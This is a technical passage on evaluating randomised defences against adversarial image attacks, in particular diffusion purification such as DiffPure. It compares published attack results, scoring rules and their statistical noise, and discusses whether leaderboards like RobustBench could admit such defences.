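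Averaging also removes any benefit from being unpredictable. If the coin-toss model averages both classifiers' scores instead of picking one, it becomes an ordinary deterministic ensemble. The ensemble may be good, but the attacker knows exactly what to attack. The theorems of Pinot, Gnecco Heredia and their colleagues are about single-draw accuracy, so a leaderboard that scored averaged classifiers couldn't show the advantage those theorems describe.

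### How many votes make a model steady

Resubmitting an image is less likely to fool a model that answers with the majority of several draws, so averaging and resubmission are less opposed than they look. The next table uses the ship, the frog and the deer again, but now the model answers by majority and the attacker submits each image ten times.

| Draws per answer | Accuracy on one submission | Right on all of 10 submissions |
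|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 20% |
| 11 | 67% | 35% |
| 101 | 67% | 60% |
| 1,001 | 67% | 67% |

With 11 draws, the model gets the frog right 75% of the time, which is too rarely to survive ten attempts. With 101 draws, this rises to about 98%, and the model matches the deterministic one at 60%. With 1,001 draws, its answers hardly ever change, and all three scores agree.

This explains why Lucas and colleagues still found a gap at 100 noisy copies per prediction. A hundred votes are enough for an image like the ship, but not always for one like the frog, and an image that the model gets right 51% of the time would need tens of thousands. The number of votes per prediction is therefore part of the defence, and a score is incomplete without it.

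### Which score fits which use

The right score depends on what the attacker gains from a single error and on how many attempts the system allows.

Logging in with a photograph is the standard case for resubmission accuracy. An attacker needs only one success, and the system can block the user after a fixed number of failures, so that number is a natural value for $M$. Wang and colleagues, who use this example, advise defenders to test at least as many draws as the number of resubmissions they expect.

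Other systems keep no record of earlier attempts. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) mentions filters for spam, phishing and child sexual abuse material, where an attacker can retry as often as they like. With unlimited retries, the model eventually errs on every image for which $p_i$ is below 1. Resubmission accuracy then falls towards zero for almost any defence that adds noise, so the measure no longer helps to rank such defences.

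Spam filters don't always call for such a harsh score, though. A spammer who sends the same message to a million people profits in proportion to the number of copies that get through, and if the filter makes a fresh draw for each copy, that number depends on single-draw accuracy. The harsh score still suits an attacker trying to get one forged invoice past one company's filter, who needs only one success, like the person trying to log in.

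An operator could also store the answer to every input and repeat it when the same input comes back. The attacker then gains nothing by resubmitting an identical input, but can still get a new random draw by changing one pixel by an invisible amount.

Majority accuracy suits an operator who runs the model many times per answer. Kassis and colleagues recommend that purification defences switch to majority voting. In one of their tests on DiffPure, accuracy under attack was 39.5% by majority vote over ten draws and 17.2% when any error among the ten counted as a failure. Kassis argues in slides on the work that testing a single purification overstates robustness and that taking the worst of several understates it. Both claims make sense for a system that votes, but for a login system that purifies each image once and allows ten attempts, the worst of ten is the correct figure.

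Kassis and colleagues also reject the average over draws because, they say, a few fragile images can dominate it. This is hard to accept, since each image contributes at most $1/N$ to the average, just as it does to majority accuracy. A better objection is that an average of 50% could mean the model is always right on half the images or right half the time on all of them.

Leaderboard maintainers don't know where people will use the models. They could publish the number of correct answers out of, say, 100 draws for every attacked image, and let readers calculate the score that fits their own case, but they would still need one score to sort the table by. If randomised and deterministic models share a table, the accuracy of the averaged or majority answer over a stated number of draws is most comparable to the deterministic figures. In a separate track where every model is randomised, single-draw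 accuracy would be equally fair to all entrants and would reward unpredictability.

### Noise and the gaps between neighbours

The choice of score also affects how much a result changes when someone repeats the test. *MEFA* includes three trials of an attack on the same diffusion defence with the same 60 images:

| Draws per answer | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
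| 1 | 48.3% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 54.4% | 5.4 points |
| 30 | 55.0% | 58.3% | 60.0% | 57.8% | 2.6 points |
| 50 | 55.0% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 56.7% | 1.7 points |

The model classified between 29 and 35 of the 60 images correctly with one draw, and between 33 and 35 with 50 draws. Three trials are too few to measure a standard deviation well, and on their own they would be weak evidence that averaging reduces the noise. But the one-draw standard deviation of 5.4 points is plausible, because random draws alone can cause a standard error of up to 6.5 points on 60 images. A smaller spread with 50 draws is also expected if only the borderline images still vary.

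Leaderboard entries are often much closer together than this. In the 2021 edition of RobustBench, the gaps between the top three CIFAR-10 models were 0.69 and 1.29 points. On 60 images, the noise with single draws is almost eight times the smaller gap, and the noise with 50 draws is still larger than both gaps.

A bigger test set reduces the noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of images if the draws for different images are independent. The table uses this rule to scale *MEFA*'s figures to the 510 images used in its main CIFAR-10 tests and to the full test set of 10,000. The last column is for the difference between two equally noisy models.

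| Images | Draws per answer | Noise for one model | Noise for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 5.4 points | 7.6 points |
| 60 | 50 | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 510 | 1 | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 510 | 50 | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |

An evaluator could distinguish two models 0.69 points apart with any confidence only by using the 10,000 images in the last row. Slow purification defences are rarely tested on that many images because attacking them all takes too long.

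Evaluators can also reduce the noise by repeating the whole test. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examines a defence that relies heavily on randomness, and reports every result as the mean and standard deviation of ten runs. The evaluators also attacked images that the model had misclassified without an attack, because a randomised model might classify such an image correctly the next time. An evaluator of a deterministic model can safely skip these images.

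Repeating a test ten times and giving the model ten draws per answer take similar amounts of computation but measure different things. Averaging ten runs gives a more precise estimate of single-draw accuracy. Using ten draws per answer creates a different, steadier classifier, whose accuracy may be higher or lower than the single-draw accuracy.

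## Whether a reliable standard attack on randomised defences exists

Any score a leaderboard uses depends on finding adversarial images that work. RobustBench's maintainers promised to lift their restrictions if reliable standard evaluations became available. DiffPure is the best case for judging whether they now exist, because at least eight teams have re-evaluated it since its publication in 2022.

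### The record up to 2022

In 2018, EOT reduced the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning and random resizing to 0%. BaRT, a 2019 defence that applies random image operations, lasted longer. Its developers tested it with BPDA, which approximates operations that have no usable gradient. In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues showed that this attack was ineffective and had probably made BaRT look too robust. They then built the strongest defence of this type that they could. The usual EOT attack reduced its accuracy by 19%, and their new attack reduced it by 83%.

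The early successes were also easier than they looked, since Gao and colleagues broke many of the same defences without EOT. Breaking these weakly random defences is little evidence that EOT works against strongly random ones.

DiffPure is a harder test, because it cleans each image in 100 denoising steps and draws new random numbers at each one.

### Getting a gradient through 100 denoising steps

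Nie, Guo and colleagues, who developed DiffPure, reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, according to *MEFA*. That was four percentage points above the best model in RobustBench's 2021 edition.

The figure depended on how they computed the attacker's gradient, which has to pass backwards through the classifier and then through all 100 denoising steps. A program normally stores every intermediate value of the forward run for this purpose, and 100 runs of a large diffusion model produce too many to store. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reached the limit of 40 gigabytes of memory at 20 steps. Attackers have mainly used three ways around the problem:

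- **The adjoint method**, which DiffPure's developers used, treats denoising as a differential equation and finds the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. It is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.
- **The surrogate process**, which Lee and Kim proposed, replaces the 100 denoising steps with a few larger ones that remove the same total amount of noise. The attacker computes ordinary gradients through this shorter process and then tests the finished images on the real defence.
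- **Gradient checkpointing** stores only the partly cleaned image after each step. On the way back, the program recomputes one step at a time from its stored image, and then discards the intermediate values. This gives the full gradient.

If $x_t$ is the image with $t$ denoising steps still to go, checkpointing applies the chain rule once per step:

$$\nabla_{x_t} L = \left(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_{t-1}} L .$$

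*MEFA* reports that this roughly doubles the computing time, while the memory required stays constant however many steps the defence takes.

DiffPure's measured accuracy depended heavily on how the attack computed gradients. When Lee and Kim ran PGD for 200 steps with 20 draws per step, accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate process. They also found that the adjoint method gave a higher accuracy for a deterministic defence, the one with a differential equation inside the network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76% with the adjoint method and 49.28% with ordinary gradients. The largest correction to DiffPure's score therefore had more to do with the length of the computation than with randomness.

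The defence's randomness also affected the measured robustness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used full gradients throughout and measured 69.04% robust accuracy with 20 attack steps and no averaging. Averaging gradients over ten random draws per step lowered this to 55.96%, and using 200 steps with 20 draws per step lowered it to 48.93%.

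The decline in DiffPure's measured robust accuracy seems to level off. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which proposes an improved purification defence, reports 45.83% for DiffPure under an attack with full gradients, 200 steps and 20 draws. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, both well within the variation between runs. Chen, Dong and colleagues had measured 53.52% in 2023, also with full gradients, but Li, Sun and colleagues say the 2023 attack used too few steps or draws. The levelling-off is reassuring, but it shows only that adding steps or draws to the same attack won't help. An attack with a wrong gradient or objective would also stop improving.

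### DiffPure's scores side by side

The next table adds three evaluations. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack designed for diffusion purification, arguing that general attack frameworks fail against it because of unstable gradients, high memory use and randomness. DiffHammer, by Wang, Fu and colleagues, is another specialised attack, and DiffBreak, by Kassis and colleagues, is a toolkit. The "smaller" classifier behind the purification is WideResNet-28-10, and the "larger" one is WideResNet-70-16. "200 × 20" means 200 attack steps with 20 draws per step.

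| Classifier | Evaluation | Gradient | Attack | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | DiffPure's developers | Adjoint | AutoAttack | One draw | 70.64% |
| Smaller | Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 × 20 | One draw | 46.84% |
| Smaller | *DiffAttack* | Approximate | Specialised | During the attack | 46.88% |
| Smaller | Liu and colleagues | Full | PGD, 20 × 10 | One draw | 55.96% |
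| Smaller | Liu and colleagues | Full | PGD, 200 × 20 | One draw | 48.93% |
| Smaller | *MEFA* | Full | APGD, 100 × 20 | One draw | 45.69% |
| Smaller | *MEFA* | Full | APGD, 100 × 20 | Average of 50 draws | 42.75% |
| Larger | DiffPure's developers | Adjoint | AutoAttack | One draw | 71.29% |
| Larger | Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 × 20 | One draw | 51.13% |
| Larger | Li, Sun and colleagues | Full | PGD, 200 × 20 | One draw | 45.83% |
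| Larger | DiffHammer | Approximate | Specialised | Any error in 10 draws | 22.66% |
| Larger | Kassis and colleagues | Full | AutoAttack, 100 × 10 | Any error in 10 draws | 17.19% |
| Larger | Kassis and colleagues | Full | AutoAttack, 100 × 10 | Majority of 10 draws | 39.45% |

These figures don't show a steady decline, because they come from different classifiers, attack settings and ways of counting. The 45.83% of Li, Sun and colleagues is one point below Lee and Kim's 46.84%, but the two figures are for different classifiers, and on the larger one the drop was more than five points. Liu and colleagues' 55.96% is newer than both and much higher because they used a tenth of the steps and half the draws to save computing time. The figures of 22.66% and 17.19% mostly reflect a harsher way of counting rather than much stronger attacks.

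The test images also differ. Lee and Kim used 512 random images, as did Li, Sun and colleagues; *MEFA* used 510; Liu and colleagues used the first 1,024 in the test set; and Kassis and colleagues used 256. The choice of images alone causes a standard error of 2.2 points with about 500 images and about 3 points with 256.

The results agree quite well after allowing for these differences. On the smaller classifier, the three attacks with at least 100 steps and 20 draws gave one-draw accuracies of 45.69%, 46.84% and 48.93%, which are statistically indistinguishable. The original 70.64% is far above all three.

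There is no such agreement on ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255. With a ResNet-50 classifier, the DiffPure paper reported 40.93% robust accuracy, and Lee and Kim measured 38.71% using only 20 attack steps. *MEFA* used 50 steps with full gradients and measured 24% with one draw. It tested only 100 images, so its standard error is about 4 points, which is too small to explain the gap.

A weak attack can also lead a leaderboard to rank defences in the wrong order. Lee and Kim tested two other purification defences, GDMP and ADP. Under BPDA, the weaker attack, GDMP scored 75.59% and ADP 66.91%. When they used PGD with better gradients, GDMP fell to 24.06% and ADP to 33.48%.

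### When one wrong answer ends the search

AutoAttack has a version for randomised models. It leaves out FAB and Square Attack and runs only the two APGD attacks, averaging over 20 draws at each step. It is the closest thing to a standard attack on randomised defences, but Liu and colleagues found a bug that makes it overestimate the robustness of purification defences.

Like the standard version, the program treats an image as adversarial as soon as the model misclassifies it once. After one unlucky draw, it therefore stops improving an image that the model nearly always gets right. Liu and colleagues repaired the program by running each candidate image 20 times and keeping the one that the model classified correctly least often. They tested the repair on DiffPure and on two defences with a smaller diffusion model, one of which uses no random numbers while removing the noise:

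| Defence | AutoAttack | Repaired AutoAttack | PGD, 20 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| Smaller model, random denoising | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| Smaller model, deterministic denoising | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

The repair lowered the scores by 6 to 11 points, but AutoAttack still wasn't the strongest attack available, since PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws had lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.93%. Lee and Kim had already noticed that AutoAttack did badly on DiffPure, leaving its robust accuracy at 63.60%, compared with 46.84% under PGD. The bug probably explains part of that gap.

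*MEFA* warns that counting the first error as a success makes an attack look too strong, whereas Liu and colleagues found that stopping at the first error makes it look too weak. Both can happen, depending on what the evaluator does with the image after that error.

Suppose that early in an attack the model still classifies an image correctly 90% of the time, and that the complete attack would reduce this to 20%, which is the correct figure to report. If the program checks the image once per step, it has a 65% chance of seeing an error within ten steps. If it stops there, an evaluator who scores the saved image on fresh draws will measure 90% accuracy and overrate the defence, while one who records the image as broken will count it as 0% and underrate the defence.

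*MEFA* gives an example of how much this can matter. DiffAttack's published accuracy for DiffPure was 46.88%. When *MEFA* reran that attack on its own 510 images and scored the finished images separately, accuracy was 55.49% with one draw and 61.57% with 50. The different images explain some of the nearly 15-point gap between the published figure and the 50-draw figure, but probably not all of it.

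The remedy in both cases is to continue the attack after the first error and score only the finished image. *MEFA* uses either the last image or the one with the highest loss. It plots one example in which the loss was much lower at the first error than later in the attack, so the first image to fool the model was a poor choice.

### DiffAttack, DiffHammer and DiffBreak

Purification defences need specially designed attacks, which makes a standard attack much less plausible. DiffAttack adds a loss at the denoising steps that is meant to push the partly cleaned image off its normal path. DiffHammer assumes that only some random draws leave the defence vulnerable, and that gradients from the others mislead the attacker.

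Kassis and colleagues argue that both refinements are unnecessary. The denoiser is a neural network, and the gradient of the classifier's loss passes through it, so an ordinary attack with accurate gradients already steers the denoiser towards images that the classifier gets wrong. On this view, earlier attacks on DiffPure failed mostly because of programming errors.

Kassis and colleagues found several such errors in earlier code. In one, rounding in a widely used software library slightly changed the time of each denoising step, so the backward pass could use different times from the forward pass. On a test image, this produced a gradient error about as large as the gradient itself at DiffPure's usual noise level. Another error was in DiffHammer's version of the surrogate process, which ran the forward pass with small steps and then computed gradients as if the steps had been larger. They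 also found that the usual 10 to 20 draws left a lot of noise in the gradient, and that this noise kept falling until about 64 draws.

They reran three attacks with corrected gradients, on the larger classifier:

| Attack on DiffPure | DiffHammer paper, any error in 10 | Corrected, any error in 10 | Corrected, majority of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full gradient | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
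| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |

Every attack became much stronger under the same scoring rule. The comparison is imperfect for the ordinary attack because the DiffHammer paper used PGD and Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack. By majority vote, the specialised attacks had almost no advantage, since 39.45% and 38.28% differ by only three images out of 256.

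Kassis and colleagues dismiss the differences in the middle column as random variation. That seems too hasty in the case of DiffHammer, which beat the ordinary attack by seven points, or 18 images. That gap would be more than two standard errors even if the two tests had used unrelated images. But DiffHammer was worse than the ordinary attack on GDMP, by 25.39% to 16.8% under majority voting. DiffAttack was slightly better than the ordinary attack on GDMP but 9.4 points worse on DiffPure for one ImageNet classifier. No attack was consistently the best, so the ordinary one is a reasonable default.

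The any-error rule makes the headline figures hard to use. As Kassis and colleagues describe it, the evaluator runs the model ten times at every attack step and stops at the first mistake. Over 100 steps, the model may have to answer correctly 1,000 times in a row. A defence with a 99.9% chance of being right on each run, however the attacker changed the image, would still fail on about 63% of images. The rule may be suitable for modelling a persistent attacker, but DiffPure's score of 17.19% is not evidence that it is wrong on most single attempts.

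Two other comparisons in the DiffBreak paper exaggerate the effect of better gradients. With one draw per image and only ten attack steps, Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% robust accuracy for DiffPure. They compare this with Liu and colleagues' 62.11%, which came from AutoAttack before the repair. They also report 30.86% under what they describe as Liu and colleagues' protocol, in which any error among 20 purifications of the final image counts as a failure. That is about 25 points below the 56.25% that Liu and colleagues got from the repaired program. However, Liu and colleagues describe the 20 runs as a way to choose the most adversarial image. If they didn't also count any single error as a failure, part of the 25-point gap comes from the change in scoring.

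DiffBreak's most useful result for a leaderboard concerns guided purification. GDMP compares the partly cleaned image with the original input at every step to keep it from drifting, so the attacker's perturbation can affect the result through both the image being cleaned and the comparison. Kassis and colleagues say that all earlier attack code ignored the comparison. This seems to have weakened attacks on GDMP by only a few points. Lee and Kim measured 24.06%, and Kassis and colleagues measured 19.53% with one draw.

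MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance has no meaningful gradient. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67% with the smaller classifier, but Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% by majority vote over 128 draws when they included the guidance gradients. A standard attack written for DiffPure would have missed this weakness, and MimicDiffusion would have led the leaderboard by almost 20 points.

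### The energy-based defence

*MEFA* reports an even larger fall, from 54.90% to 6.08%, for the energy-based defence that Hill, Mitchell and Zhu proposed in 2020. An energy function $U$ assigns low values to natural-looking images. The defence cleans an image by moving it 1,500 times towards lower energy, with a little noise $z_k$ each time:

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x^{(k)}) + \eta z_k .$$

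Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. To pass a gradient backwards through one step, the attacker needs its derivative,

$$\frac{\partial x^{(k+1)}}{\partial x^{(k)}} = I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x^{(k)}) ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2 U$ contains the second derivatives of the energy. The original defence computes $U$ with a network built from leaky ReLU units, whose output consists of two straight lines joined at zero. Their second derivative is zero everywhere except at the join, so the formula reduces to $I$. The gradient then passes back through all 1,500 steps as if the defence had done nothing to the image. That is also what BPDA assumes, so the full gradient gives the attacker no advantage over it.

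Du and colleagues, who developed *MEFA*, therefore trained a new version of the defence with smooth units. BPDA with EOT reduced this version's accuracy to 49.80%, while the full-gradient attack reduced it to 6.08%. When they re-evaluated the original version, its accuracy was still 53.5%.

The fall from 54.90% to 6.08% thus compares two different models. For the same model, the fall is from 49.80% to 6.08%. The result still casts serious doubt on the original defence. The two versions have the same structure and nearly the same clean accuracy, so it would be surprising if using smooth units were enough to remove a real robustness of 50%. A more direct test would be to create adversarial images against the smooth version and try them on the original, much as Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa did to bypass their denoiser.

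The original version is more instructive for a leaderboard. An evaluator who ran *MEFA*'s attack on it unchanged would have listed it at 53.5%. The attack worked only after somebody noticed that the second derivatives vanished and retrained the defence, steps that no standard program performs.

### What the attacks cost

*MEFA* reports that, on the same hardware, attacking DiffPure took 4 minutes per image with the surrogate process, 18 with full gradients and 23 with the adjoint method. The surrogate attack was weaker than the full-gradient attack, but not by much. It left an accuracy of 50.59% on *MEFA*'s images, about eight points higher. The adjoint method was the slowest and by far the weakest, leaving 91.67% accuracy on a sample of 100 images.

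At 18 minutes per image, attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 125 days. Organisers could still run a full evaluation by dividing the work among many machines, but few academic groups could pay for one with every new entry. Li, Sun and colleagues calculate that their attack runs the diffusion model 400,000 times for a single image (200 attack steps × 20 draws × 100 denoising steps).

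AutoAttack takes a lot of computing time here too. Liu and colleagues needed nearly 25 hours to run it on the defence with the smaller diffusion model and random denoising, five times as long as PGD with 20 steps and ten draws. On ImageNet, they needed about seven days on eight RTX 4090 graphics processors to run PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws on 1,024 images.

Better programming can speed up attacks on randomised defences. Earlier attack programs usually processed the random draws one after another. Kassis and colleagues process them in parallel and stop when the attack succeeds. They say this makes the attack up to 41 times faster and allows up to 128 draws per step on CIFAR-10. Part of the speedup comes from stopping early, but an evaluator who wants to score the strongest image can't stop after a single error.

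The defence can also be made to use less compute. Li, Sun and colleagues replaced DiffPure's 100 random denoising steps with five deterministic ones, keeping only the random noise at the start. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 90.49% to 92.38%, and accuracy under attack fell from 45.83% to 42.16%. The attack then needs 20,000 runs of the diffusion model per image, which they describe as comparable to AutoAttack in compute. A limit on denoising steps would therefore solve most of the compute problem without making this defence much worse.

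### Whether any of them meets RobustBench's condition

An attack could replace AutoAttack for randomised models only if it ran unchanged on every entry and there was evidence that tailored attacks rarely do much better. There is such evidence for AutoAttack on the deterministic models RobustBench admits, where its results are often very close to the best known ones.

AutoAttack's version for randomised models clearly fails this test. The best available candidate combines methods from several of these papers. It runs PGD for 200 steps with full gradients and at least 20 draws per step, then scores the results separately on new random draws. It would probably be reliable for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, since different teams using similar attacks have got similar figures.

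That record covers one defence and one set of images. The same attack would have overstated the robustness of MimicDiffusion without new code for the guidance, and that of the energy-based defence without retraining. It would also need an approximation for any operation in BaRT that has no gradient. Tramèr and colleagues needed a different objective to break the randomised detector, and averaging could not have supplied it. Evaluators had to find each of these problems through adaptive evaluation, by studying the defence.

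Therefore, none of the protocols meets the condition for randomised defences in general. RobustBench's maintainers could lift the rule for a narrower class, such as unguided diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 with a limit of five or ten denoising steps. They would gain little at present, because DiffPure's robust accuracy of 42% to 46% is about 30 points below that of the leaderboard's best model.

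## Whether randomness protects a model or only misleads the attack

A leaderboard that excludes randomised defences still allows their developers to submit a deterministic counterpart, which uses the same random numbers for every prediction. If the counterpart is as robust as the randomised version, the leaderboard loses very little by excluding the latter. If it is much weaker, the leaderboard leaves out a kind of protection that only randomised models have. Two groups tested how robust the counterpart is for diffusion purification and came to nearly opposite conclusions.

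### Fixing the random numbers of three defences

Lucas and colleagues made deterministic versions of three defences by resetting the random seed (the number from which a program generates its random values) before every prediction. They then attacked both versions of each defence with PGD on CIFAR-10, using the original developers' code.

With randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the image, far fewer than the usual 100. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from combining the answers for many nearby images, which works just as well with fixed noise. The fixed version loses its certificate because an attacker can design a perturbation for the exact noise patterns. This should in principle make it easier to attack, but PGD did no better against it than against the random version.

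The next defence uses an energy-based model, though not the one Hill, Mitchell and Zhu proposed. It adds noise to the image once, then refines the image without further randomness. Its two versions were almost equally robust at all four perturbation sizes tested, whether the defence refined one, two or five noisy copies in parallel.

DiffPure was the exception. Its robust accuracy was 88% in the original version, but 67% when it used the same noise pattern every time. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and using three matched the original. Since 67% is about three quarters of 88%, Lucas and colleagues attribute most of DiffPure's robustness to denoising rather than randomness.

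They advise developers to avoid randomness where possible, and otherwise to evaluate a deterministic counterpart too. This supports RobustBench's rule, since developers who follow the advice would already have a deterministic model to submit.

But two versions can also get similar scores because the attack fails on both for another reason, such as inaccurate gradients. An evaluator needs a way to rule this out.

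### Searching a small subspace

Deterministic models allow a check that doesn't depend on gradients. An evaluator can't test every perturbation, but can test a grid of perturbations that vary in only a few directions. Lucas and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Choose between one and six perpendicular directions in the space of images.
2. Divide each direction into evenly spaced values, and test every combination that lies within the perturbation budget.
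3. Test the same number of randomly chosen points in this subspace.
4. Run PGD, restricted to the same subspace, from several starting points.
5. Compare the images on which each method found an adversarial example.

The grid search tested 1,001 values in one direction. In six directions, it used nine values for each, which gives up to $9^6=531{,}441$ points per image. If the grid search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading.

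They tried this on an undefended network and on the network that keeps only its largest activations, which Tramèr and colleagues had already broken. The table shows what share of the vulnerable images each method found, counting an image as vulnerable if at least one method found it.

| Search method | Undefended network | Defended network |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
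| PGD, 1 start | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 100% | 86% |
| PGD, 20 starts | 100% | 91% |

PGD with 10 starts found every vulnerable image for the undefended network, but missed 14% of them for the defended one. In six-dimensional subspaces, PGD missed 17% even with 20 starts, while the grid search missed none. The check correctly identified a defence that makes its adversarial examples hard for gradient-based attacks to find.

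The search can expose a bad attack, but it can't show that a model is robust, because it covers only six directions in a space with 3,072 dimensions. It is also impractical for randomised models, because an error at one grid point may be due to chance. Testing each point 100 times would take up to 53 million classifications per image.

Lucas and colleagues demonstrated the search only on a defence that was deterministic from the start. They don't report using it on their fixed version of DiffPure, where it would have been a useful test of the gradients.

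### An attacker who knows every draw

Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the defence would use to classify the finished image. This makes the defence deterministic for the attacker, so the attack doesn't need to average over random draws. A deterministic version of the defence with one fixed draw should score the same accuracy on a leaderboard, because its published code would reveal that draw.

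The attack was PGD with 20 steps on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. When the attacker didn't know the random draws, the attack averaged over ten draws at each step. The last column is for diffusion models trained further on adversarial perturbations.

| Defence | Draws unknown | All draws known | All draws known, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller diffusion model, random denoising | 47.27% | 16.80% | 39.16% |
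| Smaller diffusion model, deterministic denoising | 42.19% | 4.98% | 17.09% |
| DiffPure | 55.96% | 22.76% | 51.63% |
| EDM, a newer diffusion model | 62.50% | 13.33% | 32.94% |

Every defence lost more than half of its robust accuracy, and the ranking changed. EDM was the most robust when the attacker didn't know the draws, but third when the attacker did. A leaderboard that accepted only single-draw counterparts would therefore give these defences lower scores and rank them differently.

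Liu and colleagues also revealed only some of the random numbers to the attacker. The defence with random denoising draws noise once before denoising starts and again at every step. Knowing only the starting noise barely helped, lowering accuracy from 47.27% to 45.41%. Knowing only the later noise lowered it to 35.25% or 38.00% (the paper gives both figures). With deterministic denoising, the starting noise is the only random part, and knowing it lowered accuracy to 4.98%.

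These results contradict the usual explanation for purification, which is that the added noise washes out the adversarial pattern. The defence still adds the starting noise when the attacker knows it, so any protection from washing out the pattern should have remained. Liu and colleagues conclude that purification resists attacks mainly because the attacker can't tell in which direction to perturb the input.

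The extra training helps deterministic entries. It raised DiffPure's accuracy from 22.76% to 51.63% against an attacker who knows every random draw, close to the retrained model's 62.11% against an attacker who doesn't. Developers can build some of the missing robustness into the denoiser itself, although 51.63% would still be far below the best models on RobustBench.

### Why the two studies disagree about DiffPure

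When its noise was fixed, DiffPure kept about 76% of its robust accuracy in tests by Lucas and colleagues, but 41% in tests by Liu and colleagues. The results probably differ mainly because the two groups computed gradients differently.

Lucas and colleagues used DiffPure's published code with one of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. That code computes gradients with the adjoint method, as Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) describe in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. Lee and Kim found that this method greatly overstates DiffPure's robustness, and Li, Sun and colleagues describe it as a flawed attack. Liu and colleagues instead computed full gradients with checkpointing.

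The 88% is suspiciously close to the 89.02% clean accuracy that Nie and colleagues measured for DiffPure, so the attack had almost no effect on the original version. Comparing the two versions under this attack can't show how much robustness comes from randomness. The 67% for the fixed version is probably also much too high, because it came from the same attack.

It is also unclear which noise Lucas and colleagues fixed. They write that the initial noise is DiffPure's only random component, but the equations in the DiffPure paper include fresh noise throughout the denoising. If they fixed only the initial noise, their "deterministic" version was still random. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that fixing only that noise should have made little difference, yet accuracy fell by 21 points. Resetting a seed can also fix later draws from the same generator, which might explain the larger-than-expected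 fall.

Inaccurate gradients can also exaggerate the value of randomness. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure's random denoising with a deterministic version that kept only the starting noise. Robust accuracy was 70.64% for the random version and 39.86% for the deterministic one, which they suggested was more vulnerable because it was less random. The gap is much smaller with better gradients. Liu and colleagues' figures for the two smaller models differ by only 5 points, and Li, Sun and colleagues lost less than 4 points when they replaced DiffPure's 100 random steps with five deterministic ones. Most of the original 31-point gap was probably due to an attack that worked poorly against random denoising.

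The findings for the other two defences don't depend on DiffPure's code. The smoothing result is also easy to explain, since smoothing combines many noisy runs for each answer while DiffPure normally uses one. Liu and colleagues stress that averaging over the noise can smooth out a model's weak spots, but a single noisy run doesn't.

### Two sources of measured robustness

Yuezhang and Wei, in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, independently tested purification with fixed noise and proposed a way to divide up its robustness. If $\xi$ stands for all the random numbers in one run, their decomposition is

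$$\text{measured robustness} = \text{robustness with } \xi \text{ fixed and known} + \text{remainder}.$$

They call the first term "bona fide" robustness and attribute the rest to attacks that point in the wrong direction because the attacker and the defence used different random numbers.

On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a diffusion defence with a clean accuracy of about 86% had a robust accuracy of 71.9% under PGD. Averaging 15 draws per step lowered this to 59.3%, and fixing the noise lowered it to 23.7%. On 200 ImageNet images at a budget of 4/255, the corresponding figures were 63.7%, 59.0% and 29.5%. The ImageNet attack used BPDA because full gradients were too computationally demanding, so the 29.5% is probably too high.

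Yuezhang and Wei argue that EOT can't remove the remainder. EOT looks for a perturbation that works against the average of all possible runs, but the defence classifies the image with a single run. They compare this to a transfer attack, in which an attacker designs an adversarial image for one model and uses it on another.

They measured how different the runs are. Perturbations designed for two different fixed draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. The correlation between a perturbation from EOT and one designed for the draw that the defence actually used was 0.17, an angle of about 80 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for unrelated directions. When they designed a perturbation for one draw and tested it on another, accuracy was still 77.4%.

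One explanation for why direction matters so much is geometric. Around each image, the directions that fool the classifier form a cap, like the area around the North Pole on a globe, and an attack succeeds if it points inside the cap. A test of this on an undefended classifier gradually turned random perturbations towards the most harmful direction. On a typical image, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% over only about a ninth of the way, so the cap has a fairly sharp edge.

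The robustness that survives fixed noise comes instead from the diffusion model moving similar images closer together. Purification reduced the distance of perturbed copies from their centre from about 1.0 to 0.24, so an attacked image ends up close to where the clean one would have. With varying noise, the distance grew to 3.28.

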